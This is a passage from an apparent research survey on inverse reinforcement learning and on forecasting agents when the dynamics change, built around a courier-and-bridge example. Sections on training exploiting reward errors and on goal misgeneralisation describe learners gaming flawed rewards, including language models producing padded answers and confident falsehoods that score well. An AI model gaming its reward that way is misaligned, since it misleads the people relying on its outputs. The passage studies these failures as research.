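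The algorithm often selected mazes that the expert could not solve. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal, which an observer can explain by a large reward at the goal or by smaller rewards along the way. When the goals are out of reach but the rest of the maze is open, the expert chooses its actions uniformly at random. If some ordinary square had a hidden reward, the expert would tend to go there, so its random movement shows that the reward is the same across the squares it can reach. This rules out many of the explanations that the solvable mazes allow, which is why a demonstration in which the expert reaches no goal can be more informative than another successful one.

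These problems are small, with at most 49 states and five actions. The algorithm has to compute an optimal policy for every environment it uses. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to future work and suggest applying the method to the last layer of a neural network. The observer in the experiments also knows the dynamics of every environment and the expert's temperature. An observer of real couriers would have to watch them through several bridge timetables, and the couriers' preferences would have to stay the same throughout.

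## Choosing one reward and training on it

An observer who has watched the courier under only one bridge timetable still has to choose one of the many rewards that fit the courier's behaviour. The observer then has to estimate that reward from a limited record and train a learner on the estimate, and both steps add errors.

### Normalisation

Researchers usually choose by imposing a normalisation. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) write the common normalisations in a single form, which must hold in every state s:

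$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s)$$

The weights μ sum to 1 in each state, and the observer supplies the number g(s). Putting all the weight on one action, the anchor action, fixes that action's reward. Equal weights fix the average reward in the state. Either choice supplies the one number per state that the data do not determine.

Suppose the observer knows that a delivery is worth 10 to the courier but does not know the penalty for taking either route. Each row of the table uses a different normalisation at the depot. All four rewards fit the courier's behaviour in training, where it tries the bridge 83.2 percent of the time. The last column gives the forecast at temperature 1 if the bridge opens only 30 percent of the time.

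| Normalisation | Bridge | Road | Forecast for the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road set to −3 (true) | −1 | −3 | 47% |
| Bridge set to 0 | 0 | −1.78 | 68% |
| Average set to 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 83% |
| Road set to 0 | 1.46 | 0 | 92% |

Using the road as the anchor and setting its reward to zero adds 3 to the road's reward, 2.46 to the bridge's and nothing to the door's. Adding the same number to every reward would be harmless, but these unequal additions matter once the bridge's transition probabilities change.

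In medicine, a natural anchor is to give no treatment. Setting its reward to zero in every state would mean that an hour without treatment is as good for a patient in shock as for a stable one. Hao and colleagues describe an alternative for when hospital records contain patients' outcomes under standard care. The observer can then use the average outcome in each state as g and the frequencies of the standard treatments as μ. This works if the recorded outcomes measure the same reward the expert is pursuing.

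A good fit does not show that a normalisation is true. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so the method would return a reward even for a courier who chose routes at random. A confidence interval does not test the normalisation either. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops statistical inference for quantities such as the value of a policy under a different transition law, with or without a normalised reward. An interval around such a value covers sampling error, but not the error from wrongly assuming that the road was free.

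### Averaging over the fitting rewards

An observer with no good basis for choosing one of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour could average over all of them. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli look for the policy with the smallest average loss in the new environment, where the loss under each fitting reward is the best achievable value minus the policy's value. The best achievable value does not depend on the policy chosen, and a policy's value is linear in the reward. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore optimal for the average reward, which they call the centroid.

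The set of fitting rewards is unbounded, so the observer must choose which part of it to average over. A common choice gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this favours some policies before any data arrive, because more of the rewards in that range explain those policies. They instead limit the size of the value function and of the advantages (the difference between each action's value and the state's value), which gives every policy the same weight in the training environment.

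For a soft-optimal agent, the centroid is then log π(a|s), up to rescaling. Every reward that fits the policy equals λ log π plus a shaping term built from some value function v. If v is equally likely to be positive or negative in each state, the shaping terms average to zero, leaving λ log π.

This is the reward that reproduces the clone under any dynamics. If an observer starts with no information about the shaping term and averages over it evenly, IRL therefore gives the same policy as behavioural cloning. The observer can estimate this reward from demonstrations alone because the formula does not contain the transition probabilities.

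Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show a similar effect for an ordinary optimal expert. In this case, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions. On a ten-by-ten grid, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stayed put. In the new grid, every arrow action moved the agent the opposite way. The centroid still rewarded the arrow action the expert chose, even though that action now led away from the expert's destination. Planning with the centroid produced a policy similar to one designed to match the expert's frequencies of states and actions as closely as the new grid allowed.

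### Choosing for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the answer whose largest possible loss is smallest:

$$x^\star \in \arg\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r,x)$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of fitting rewards and L(r, x) is the loss from answering x if r is the true reward. If the answer is a single number and the loss is its distance from the truth, the best choice is the midpoint of the range that the fitting rewards allow, and the largest possible error is half the width of that range.

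In the two-route example with the left route blocked at its entrance, rewards that fit the observed behaviour can predict any probability of going left, so a forecast of 50 percent could be wrong by as much as 50 points. If the observer knows that the reward for the first step left is between −3 and −1, the probability must lie between e^−3 and e^−1, or 5.0 and 36.8 percent. The true value is 13.5 percent. Forecasting the midpoint, 20.9 percent, limits the error to 15.9 points, while a forecast from an arbitrary fitting reward within the known range could be off by as much as 31.8 points.

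Lazzati and Metelli tested the approach on a simulated road with three lanes and three kinds of object that a person, Alice, valued differently. They estimated how much more Alice valued always steering right than always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. Six pieces of evidence about her preferences, some demonstrations and some comparisons, were consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The method returned 0.2 and guaranteed an error of at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward that fit the evidence could have given an error of up to 1.64. The range includes zero, so the evidence did not establish even which policy Alice preferred. The guarantee shows this uncertainty, which is its main advantage over a single recovered reward.

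Their algorithm compares two given policies. Computing a policy that is best in the worst case is generally hard. It also requires some limit on the rewards, because otherwise every policy's worst loss is infinite.

Averaging and worst-case choice are designed to produce good performance, and they can predict behaviour poorly. Suppose two rewards fit equally well. In the new environment, one gives three routes values of 10, 0 and 6, and the other gives them 0, 10 and 6. The third route has the best average and the smallest worst-case loss, so an engineer should choose it. But an optimal agent would never take it under either reward, so a forecaster should give each of the other two routes a probability of one half.

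### Estimating the reward and solving the new problem

Even with the right normalisation, limited data is still a problem. Hao and colleagues study an observer who has demonstrations from the training environment and a record of transitions, but not rewards, from the new one. The obvious approach is to estimate the reward first, then treat the estimate as known and solve for the new policy.

To estimate the reward, they solve an equation for a function q₁ of state and action:

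$$q_1 = u + \gamma_1 P_1^\mu q_1$$

Here u is the log action probability minus g (assuming a uniform reference policy), and P₁^μ averages over next states under the training dynamics and next actions under μ. The reward is q₁ minus its μ-weighted average in the same state, plus g. With finite data and an imperfect fit, the two sides of the equation differ slightly, and this difference is the residual.

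The error in a solution can be much larger than the residual. With a single state and action, u = 1 and γ₁ = 0.9, the solution is 10. For an estimate of 10.5, the right-hand side is 10.45, so the residual is only −0.05 although the error is 0.5. When such errors differ between actions, the sequential method carries them into the new problem as errors in the reward. Their effect is of first order, so it shrinks only in proportion to the error, and nothing cancels it. It also accumulates over time. For example, overestimating the reward by 0.1 at every step adds 2 to a value discounted at 0.95.

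The joint method solves the equations for both environments in one optimisation. Near the solution, this is equivalent to replacing the residual b₂ of the new environment's Bellman equation with

$$\tilde b_2 = b_2 + (I-\Pi_\mu)(I-\gamma_1 P_1^\mu)^{-1}\, b_1$$

where b₁ is the residual of the equation for q₁ and Π_μ takes the μ-weighted average in each state. The inverse matrix turns the residual back into the error that caused it, with the sign reversed. In the one-state case it divides −0.05 by 0.1, which gives −0.5 and cancels the error exactly.

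Errors remain in the estimated transition probabilities of both environments and in the expert's estimated action probabilities. The main analysis treats the action probabilities as known, though an appendix derives a further correction for errors in them. The joint method also solves a larger problem, so it does not necessarily perform better in every sample.

The guarantees for both methods depend on which states and actions the data cover. The record from the new environment must include the states the new optimal policy would visit and the actions it would take there. The demonstrations must cover what the anchor policy would visit under the old dynamics, and the expert must sometimes take the anchor action. The joint method's bound also requires the demonstrations to cover the situations the new optimal policy reaches. If closing the bridge sends couriers via a harbour they never visited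 in training, these guarantees do not apply.

Hao and colleagues tested the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. They changed how patients respond to treatment, the discount factor and the temperature, but the same transitions remained possible. They used 25,000 episodes of 20 steps from the new environment. The table gives results for 2,500 demonstration episodes. Value error is the mean squared error in the state values, and regret is the value lost by following the learned policy.

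| New temperature | Value error, sequential | Value error, joint | Regret, sequential | Regret, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

At the lowest temperature, the joint method removed 92 percent of the sequential method's value error but less than 2 percent of its regret. Nearly all of the sequential method's value error came from misjudging how much the chosen actions were worth, rather than from choosing different actions. For a soft-optimal expert who re-optimises, the joint method therefore predicts how well off the expert will be much better than the sequential method does, but predicts the expert's actions only slightly better.

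A learned reward's distance from the true reward can be a poor predictor of the behaviour it produces. One variant started from the sequential solution and learned a joint correction. Its recovered reward had a squared error of 18.6, compared with 4.8 for the full joint method, but the two methods had the same regret to three decimal places.

More demonstrations would shrink these errors but would not correct a false anchor or a wrong model of the agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate one reduced them.

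### How training exploits errors in the reward

A learner looks for whatever scores highest, so it tends to find options whose reward has been overestimated. The more options it can search, the larger the error is likely to be. Suppose ten routes are equally good and the observer's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner picks the route with the highest estimate, which is on average 1.54 too high. With 100 routes, it is on average 2.51 too high.

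An error in the learned reward does more harm when the learner can collect that reward repeatedly. Suppose that couriers have to go round by the harbour and that the last leg has a reward of −3, so delivering from there is worth −3 + 9 = 6. The true reward for waiting at the harbour is zero, but the learned reward is 0.7. Waiting forever is worth 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7, so an optimal learner never delivers the parcel. A learned reward of −0.7 would have done no harm, because the learner would not have waited there.

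Many IRL methods would catch such an error in the training environment, because a learner that loitered at the harbour would not match the demonstrations. The observer has no demonstrations to compare with in the new environment. The changed dynamics may also make the harbour easy to reach for the first time, or remove the better route that used to keep the learner away. *GIFT* (2026), a method for robots, addresses the problem that a learned reward may give arbitrary or misleading values to states the training data did not cover. It bases the reward on the person's high-level intent instead of on correlations in the training data.

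*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same process in language models. People judge answers from one distribution, but a model trained on the resulting reward produces answers from another, including some for which the judgements constrain the reward poorly. The model can then produce padded answers and confident falsehoods that score well. A learner that spends much of its time in states absent from the demonstrations is a simple warning sign for a forecaster.

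### Implicit and explicit rewards in language models

Language models allow a controlled comparison between a reward contained in a policy and one learned separately. Both are learned from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the preferred answer labelled. An explicit reward model learns to score answers, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, trains the language model itself to favour the preferred answers.

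The second approach also yields a reward. Suppose a language model maximises a reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x, minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model π_ref. Its best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term c(x) cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. With a uniform reference model, this is the log-policy reward again.

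These experiments change the inputs but not the dynamics. Adding a word to a text always produces the longer text, whatever the topic or language. The results are therefore relevant to the harbour, where the reward has to extend to unfamiliar states, but not to the bridge, where a familiar action has a new effect.

Lin, Seto and colleagues found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) that the two kinds of reward ranked familiar answers about equally well. On unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3 percent on average and 7 percent at most.

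Later measurements complicate this account. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with the same data and loss function. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward was higher for the preferred answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
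|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Answers reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model when the wording changed, but after training on chat it was almost 10 points better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues explain only the first result. An explicit model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, so a training step that raises one answer's score also tends to raise the scores of answers with similar meanings. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, the pieces of words that the model outputs. Making one token more probable can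 make a synonym less probable, which lowers the reward of an equally good answer that uses the synonym.

In a small experiment that isolates the effect, models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit rewards still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2 percent of the time.

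Another proposed explanation was that an implicit reward has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, because they are much easier to check than to find. The implicit reward recognised them with 99.3 percent accuracy on new networks, although the underlying model could not generate any.

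*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, gives a less controlled comparison. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 55.4 percent, against 70.0 for an explicit reward model of the same size, but the two came from different base models and data. Part of the gap may come from how implicit rewards are trained. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) suggests that implicit rewards that score partial answers are weak partly because what training optimises doesn't match how the scores are later used. Its method trains the reward directly on partial answers. The resulting reward located reasoning mistakes and picked the best of several answers more accurately than earlier implicit rewards did.

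## Whether the agent will pursue the same reward after the change

Even if an observer recovers the courier's true reward and trains a learner that optimises it without error, the forecast for the new bridge timetable can still be wrong, because it also assumes that the courier will adapt. The learner was trained from scratch under the new timetable, but the courier has habits from the old one and may not know about the change.

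### Agents that replan, relearn or stay the same

An agent that plans from a stored model of the dynamics can change its behaviour as soon as it learns of the new timetable. A model-free agent stores only values or habits and adjusts them with experience. A frozen agent keeps applying a fixed rule to whatever it perceives, as a neural network does once its developers stop updating its weights.

The table shows how often each kind of courier tries the bridge after the bridge goes from opening 80 percent of the time to 30 percent. The relearning courier uses a soft version of Q-learning with a step size of 0.1, starting from values that were correct under the old timetable. Each update uses the average outcome of an attempt, to remove the effect of chance.

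| Attempts at the bridge since the change | Replans at once | Relearns | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 47% | 69% | 83% |
| 20 | 47% | 59% | 83% |
| 50 | 47% | 48% | 83% |

The forecast from the true reward is 47 percent throughout. It is right at once for the replanning courier, roughly right after 50 attempts for the relearning courier, and never right for the frozen courier. To predict the relearning courier's tenth attempt, an observer would also need to know its old values and its step size. The replanning courier behaves like the frozen one until it receives the news of the timetable.

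### Copying a frozen policy

A frozen agent's policy does not change, so applying the old policy to the new inputs predicts its behaviour correctly by definition. An observer who has a copy of the agent, such as a network's weights, can run it in a simulator of the new environment without inferring anything. If the observer has only a record of the agent's behaviour, they must fit a clone to it, and the clone may differ from the agent's policy.

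A clone may mispredict an agent whose rule has not changed if the record of its behaviour leaves out something the agent reacts to. Suppose a courier can see a signal lamp from the depot and tries the bridge 95 percent of the time when the lamp is green and 36 percent when it is red. If the lamp is green on 80 percent of mornings, the courier tries the bridge on 83.2 percent of them. If a new timetable makes the lamp green on only 30 percent of mornings, that figure falls to 53.7 percent, but a clone fitted to a record that omits the lamp still predicts 83.2 percent.

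Small errors also add up over long tasks. A clone that departs from the agent's choice once in a hundred steps completes a 50-step route without a mistake only 61 percent of the time, and its first mistake may take it somewhere the record does not cover. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that supervised learning of long-range, goal-directed behaviour is often difficult without a reward function. A reward can therefore help predict even a frozen agent, if the agent, following its fixed rule, happens to pursue the same goal in places where the observer has never seen it.

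### How people adjust to changed transitions

People seem to fall between the replanning and frozen couriers. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task that separates changes of reward from changes of transitions. Participants first see two sequences of three images, each sequence followed by a different reward. They then see each sequence from the second image onward, after a change. In one condition, the experimenters swap the two rewards. In the other, they swap the third images, each of which keeps its old reward. Either change reverses which starting image is better. Finally, participants say which starting image they prefer, without having seen either one since the change.

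In one experiment, 58 people each played 20 such games, including control games in which nothing changed. Their preferences shifted after both kinds of change but not in the control games. The shift was larger when the rewards had changed than when the transitions had (t = 2.89, p < 0.01), a modest gap of about 0.38 standard deviations of the difference between a person's two scores. Participants also took longer to answer after a change of transitions. They improved with practice, but there was no sign that practice narrowed the gap. In a second experiment, people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, and they again adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions.

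An agent that replanned completely would have adjusted equally well to both changes, while one that relied on a stored successor representation would have adjusted only to the new rewards. A mixture of the two fitted the participants' behaviour best. A forecast that assumes full replanning would therefore overestimate how far people like these adjust at first to a change of dynamics, and a clone would underestimate it. The games were short and their transitions were deterministic, so the size of the gap may be different for a courier on a real route.

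### Separating a reward from a way of planning

When an agent fails to adjust, it may want something other than the observer thought, or it may be pursuing the same thing badly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer cannot tell which from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R). Any reward can be paired with a planner that produces this policy, since a planner can ignore the reward and always return π.

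Four accounts of an optimal courier who always tries the bridge show what this means for a forecast. The accounts assign rewards to trying the bridge, taking the road and arriving.

| Planner | Bridge | Road | Arrival | Forecast if the bridge opens 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the discounted total | −1 | −3 | 10 | Road |
| Minimises the discounted total | 1 | 3 | −10 | Road |
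| Maximises the next reward only | 1 | 0 | 0 | Bridge |
| Always picks the bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | Bridge |

The first two accounts make the same forecast under every timetable, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so a forecaster can use either. But an engineer who built a robot to maximise the second reward would get one that keeps trying the unreliable bridge, which is the worse route under the true reward. The last two accounts give a different forecast from the first two, so choosing between these pairs matters for prediction as well.

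Observing the courier under more timetables does not remove this problem, although it can remove the one caused by potential shaping. Seeing the courier switch to the road rules out a planner that always picks the bridge, but not one that lists a separate action for each timetable.

A preference for simple explanations does not exclude the accounts that seem contrived, at least by the measure Armstrong and Mindermann use. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a few instructions, so adding those instructions to a program for any account that fits gives a program for the policy. No account can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The third and fourth accounts can each be built from the policy with a few more instructions, so they are about as simple as any account can be. The second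 account is about as simple as the first, because reversing the signs also takes only a few instructions.

They also argue that a realistic account of a person is more complex than these degenerate ones because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the conclusion that simplicity does not single out the realistic account doesn't depend on it.

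A weak point in this argument is that "a few instructions" may matter a lot. If each extra bit of program halves an account's prior probability, 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely, so the reversed account might be very improbable after all. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and for any account, one can design a language that makes it short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the basic operations are short, and concede that how to define "reasonable" is an open problem.

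They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People share many of these, which is how they can agree about each other's motives. For example, an observer can reasonably assume that a courier didn't take the job to avoid delivering parcels.

### Small errors in the behavioural model

IRL algorithms assume a model of the agent, for instance that it is soft-optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how far an agent can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes badly wrong. They measure the error by how differently the inferred and true rewards rank policies, on their scale from 0 to 1.

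For any behavioural model that changes smoothly with the reward, including the soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce an error close to 1 in the inferred reward. Suppose a soft-optimal agent at temperature 1 chooses once between two roads and values the first 0.01 more than the second. It takes the first road 50.25 percent of the time, but an observer who records 49.75 percent will infer that it prefers the second.

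The inferred reward is just as sensitive to errors in the discount factor and the dynamics. If the observer assumes a discount factor that differs at all from the agent's, or has the transition probabilities slightly wrong, the error can reach 0.5, at which point the inferred and true rewards are nearly unrelated. The discount factor is a practical concern because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

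Assuming the wrong temperature rescales the inferred reward but doesn't change how it ranks policies. For example, assuming a temperature of 2 instead of 1 doubles the reward. The forecast for the new environment doesn't change either if the observer uses the same wrong temperature there, because the action probabilities depend only on the reward divided by the temperature.

These results describe worst cases, and they concern the agent's preferences more than its behaviour. The measure does not account for the size of a reward. In the two-road example, the true preference and the reversed one both predict a nearly even split, and they will still do so in any new environment where the agent cannot collect the small difference many times. The results on discounting, dynamics and transfer between environments all rely on very large shaping or redistribution terms. Skalse and Abate suggest that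 restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, provided the set still includes the true reward.

Another option is to improve the behavioural model, either by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data (*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Armstrong and Mindermann's result is an obstacle to learning the model unless the data include something besides behaviour, such as tasks whose reward the observer already knows.

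### False beliefs about the dynamics

Someone can plan well and still do badly because they are wrong about how the environment works. Suppose the bridge opens 80 percent of the time but the courier thinks it opens only 60 percent of the time. At temperature 1, the courier tries it 74 percent of the time. An observer who knows the other rewards but assumes that the courier knows the true odds will infer a reward of −1.48 for each attempt, when the true reward is −1. If the city then publishes a timetable with the bridge open 30 percent of the time, and the courier believes it, the observer will forecast 32 percent bridge use, but the actual rate will be 47 percent.

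In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer a person's beliefs about the dynamics from behaviour. They first observe the person performing tasks whose rewards are known. They then search for the dynamics under which the person's actions would have been soft-optimal, and use these believed dynamics to infer the rewards of new tasks. A single task is not enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to the target would explain almost any behaviour. They therefore use several tasks, or assume that the person's beliefs resemble the true dynamics.

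In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) failed to recover the reward of a user with false beliefs, but IRL that used the user's inferred beliefs recovered it accurately. A third method, which inferred rewards and beliefs together without any known rewards, did better than chance but much worse than the second.

Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then had a program work out where each player expected an action to lead and choose the action that would actually lead there. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement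 "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, though nobody could check them against what the players actually believed. The believed dynamics had at most seven adjustable parameters in the continuous tasks, and the method assumes that beliefs stay fixed. A forecaster facing a new timetable needs to know what the courier will believe about it, and may not be able to infer this from the courier's old behaviour.

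### Information missing from the record

Steinhardt and Evans describe other ways an observer can misread a person. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes the person knew the opening hours may conclude that they wanted a walk. If the observer wrongly thinks an action was available, the person will seem to have avoided it on purpose.

Procrastination is hard to interpret. In one simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. After six days, an IRL model that assumes optimal choice with some noise infers with high confidence that finishing matters less to Alice than the effort it takes. Once she does the work, the model returns to roughly its original estimate and treats the whole sequence as noise. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to the immediate present, never reaches high confidence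 that Alice doesn't care about finishing.

A wrong reward can also predict the training data very well. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. But if a shortcut to the goal appears, the theory wrongly predicts that the person will keep doing the task. Accuracy on the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward will still predict well after a change.

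Steinhardt and Evans also give an example in which good prediction does not require the right values. Bob is a smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately across many hypothetical situations, but he may be addicted and not value it. The theory is therefore useful for forecasting his behaviour, though someone trying to help him should not rely on it.

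### The reward an agent was trained on

Developers often know exactly which reward they used to train an artificial agent, but they still need to infer what it learned to pursue, because that may be something that merely coincided with the reward during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. "Collect the coin" and "go right" had fitted the training behaviour equally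 well, and Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity of rewards in IRL.

An agent's score can suggest partial success even when the agent is not pursuing the reward. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. When the coin was out of its way, the trained agent went past it.

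In other games, agents learned different substitutes for the intended goal. One agent was trained to find yellow diagonal lines in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Another was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned rewards for opening chests, which used up keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

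These tests kept the rules of movement the same, so they mostly show how a learned goal extends to unfamiliar situations. Langosco and colleagues did change the dynamics in one experiment, by making the wall at the end of the CoinRun level permeable. Training had also produced a critic, a network that estimates the value of each state, and it gave the highest value to standing just left of the wall. An agent acting on those values would have stayed there or come back, but in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The agent's own value estimates therefore failed to predict its behaviour.

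These agents were frozen during testing. To check whether a reward could still describe their behaviour, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid: it was heading for some goal square, or it was following an arbitrary fixed policy. When the goal moved and the agent went to its old location, the goal explanation had a probability of 0.9999. When the agent had memorised one route and got stuck after its starting point changed, the goal explanation had a probability of only 0.07. The right reward can therefore predict a frozen agent's behaviour well in an unfamiliar situation, but it need not be the reward the developers wrote.

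### Separating the candidate goals

Small changes to the training data sometimes remove the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun fell sharply when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. The ambiguity was harder to remove in mazes, where an agent trained with its goal in the upper right corner kept using that location as a guide until training varied the goal's position over quite a large region.

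*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to find informative levels automatically. A second program, the designer, keeps changing the mix of training levels to increase the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret on levels where the coin is elsewhere, so the designer makes those levels more common, even if they were initially rare. This helped reduce misgeneralisation. Choosing the levels with the lowest return is less reliable, because the designer may select levels where no agent could score well.

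A forecaster can also read the policy directly if it is simple enough. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree, in a grid where the goal and a patch of lava never moved. The tree solved that grid, but its rules showed that the agent had not learned to seek the goal in general. The researchers then created test grids with the goal and lava in other places. Reading the policy can reveal this kind of problem before the environment changes, though a large neural network is much harder to read.

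A proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that if the training environments do not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) allows for this ambiguity by deriving the set of actions the agent might take after a change, given all the world models it might have, including its beliefs about rewards and about how other variables affect each other. Like the economists' bounds, this set can be too wide to be useful, but it shows the forecaster what the old behaviour does not rule out.

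### Matching the simulated learner to the agent

A forecast from training a fresh learner in the new environment also depends on how that learner works. For an artificial agent whose weights no longer change, a better simulation would train a copy in the old environment with the agent's original reward and algorithm, then run the copy unchanged in the new one. Langosco and colleagues observed consistent behaviour across several random seeds, so a second CoinRun agent trained this way would probably have run past the coin, as the first did. A fresh learner trained on the coin reward in levels with randomly placed coins would have learned to go to the coin, giving the opposite forecast.

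*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how to predict what an agent will do in environments it has not seen, given how developers trained it. The study tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 new environments. This approach does not work for the courier, whose training nobody can repeat. For a person or animal that relearns gradually, the simulation should at least start from the old habits rather than from zero.

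An agent that doesn't explore may never reach the policy that the learner finds. Suppose the bridge has opened only 30 percent of the time for years, and an optimal courier, who values the road at 6 and the bridge at 5.48, has always taken the road. The city then repairs the bridge so that it opens 80 percent of the time, which raises its value to 7.56. A simulated learner that tries both routes will discover this and switch, but a courier who never experiments and hears nothing about the repair will keep taking the road. The soft-optimal courier would soon find out, because that courier was already taking the bridge 47 percent of the time before the repair.

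The learner's exploration can also distort the forecast. If the learner chooses between the road and the bridge at random on 10 percent of mornings and otherwise takes the bridge, it will take the road on 5 percent of mornings, even after it has learned that the bridge is better. The observer should remove this randomness before making the forecast, unless the agent explores in the same way.

A mismatched temperature can cause a large prediction error. When the bridge's chance of opening drops from 80 to 30 percent, the soft-optimal courier at temperature 1 tries it 47 percent of the time. A learner trained on the true reward at temperature 0.25 predicts 12 percent, and ordinary Q-learning predicts that the courier will never try it.

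Finally, two policies can be equally good, as when each attempt at the bridge carries a penalty of 2.28, and chance may then determine which one a learner settles on. If half of the simulated runs end with the bridge and half with the road, a forecast of 50 percent is reasonable for the first morning, but it does not mean that the courier will alternate. A courier who chose independently each morning would have a 1 in 512 chance of taking the same route ten times in a row, whereas one who has settled into a habit will do so every time. After observing a single trip by a courier with a settled habit, the forecaster should expect the same route again.
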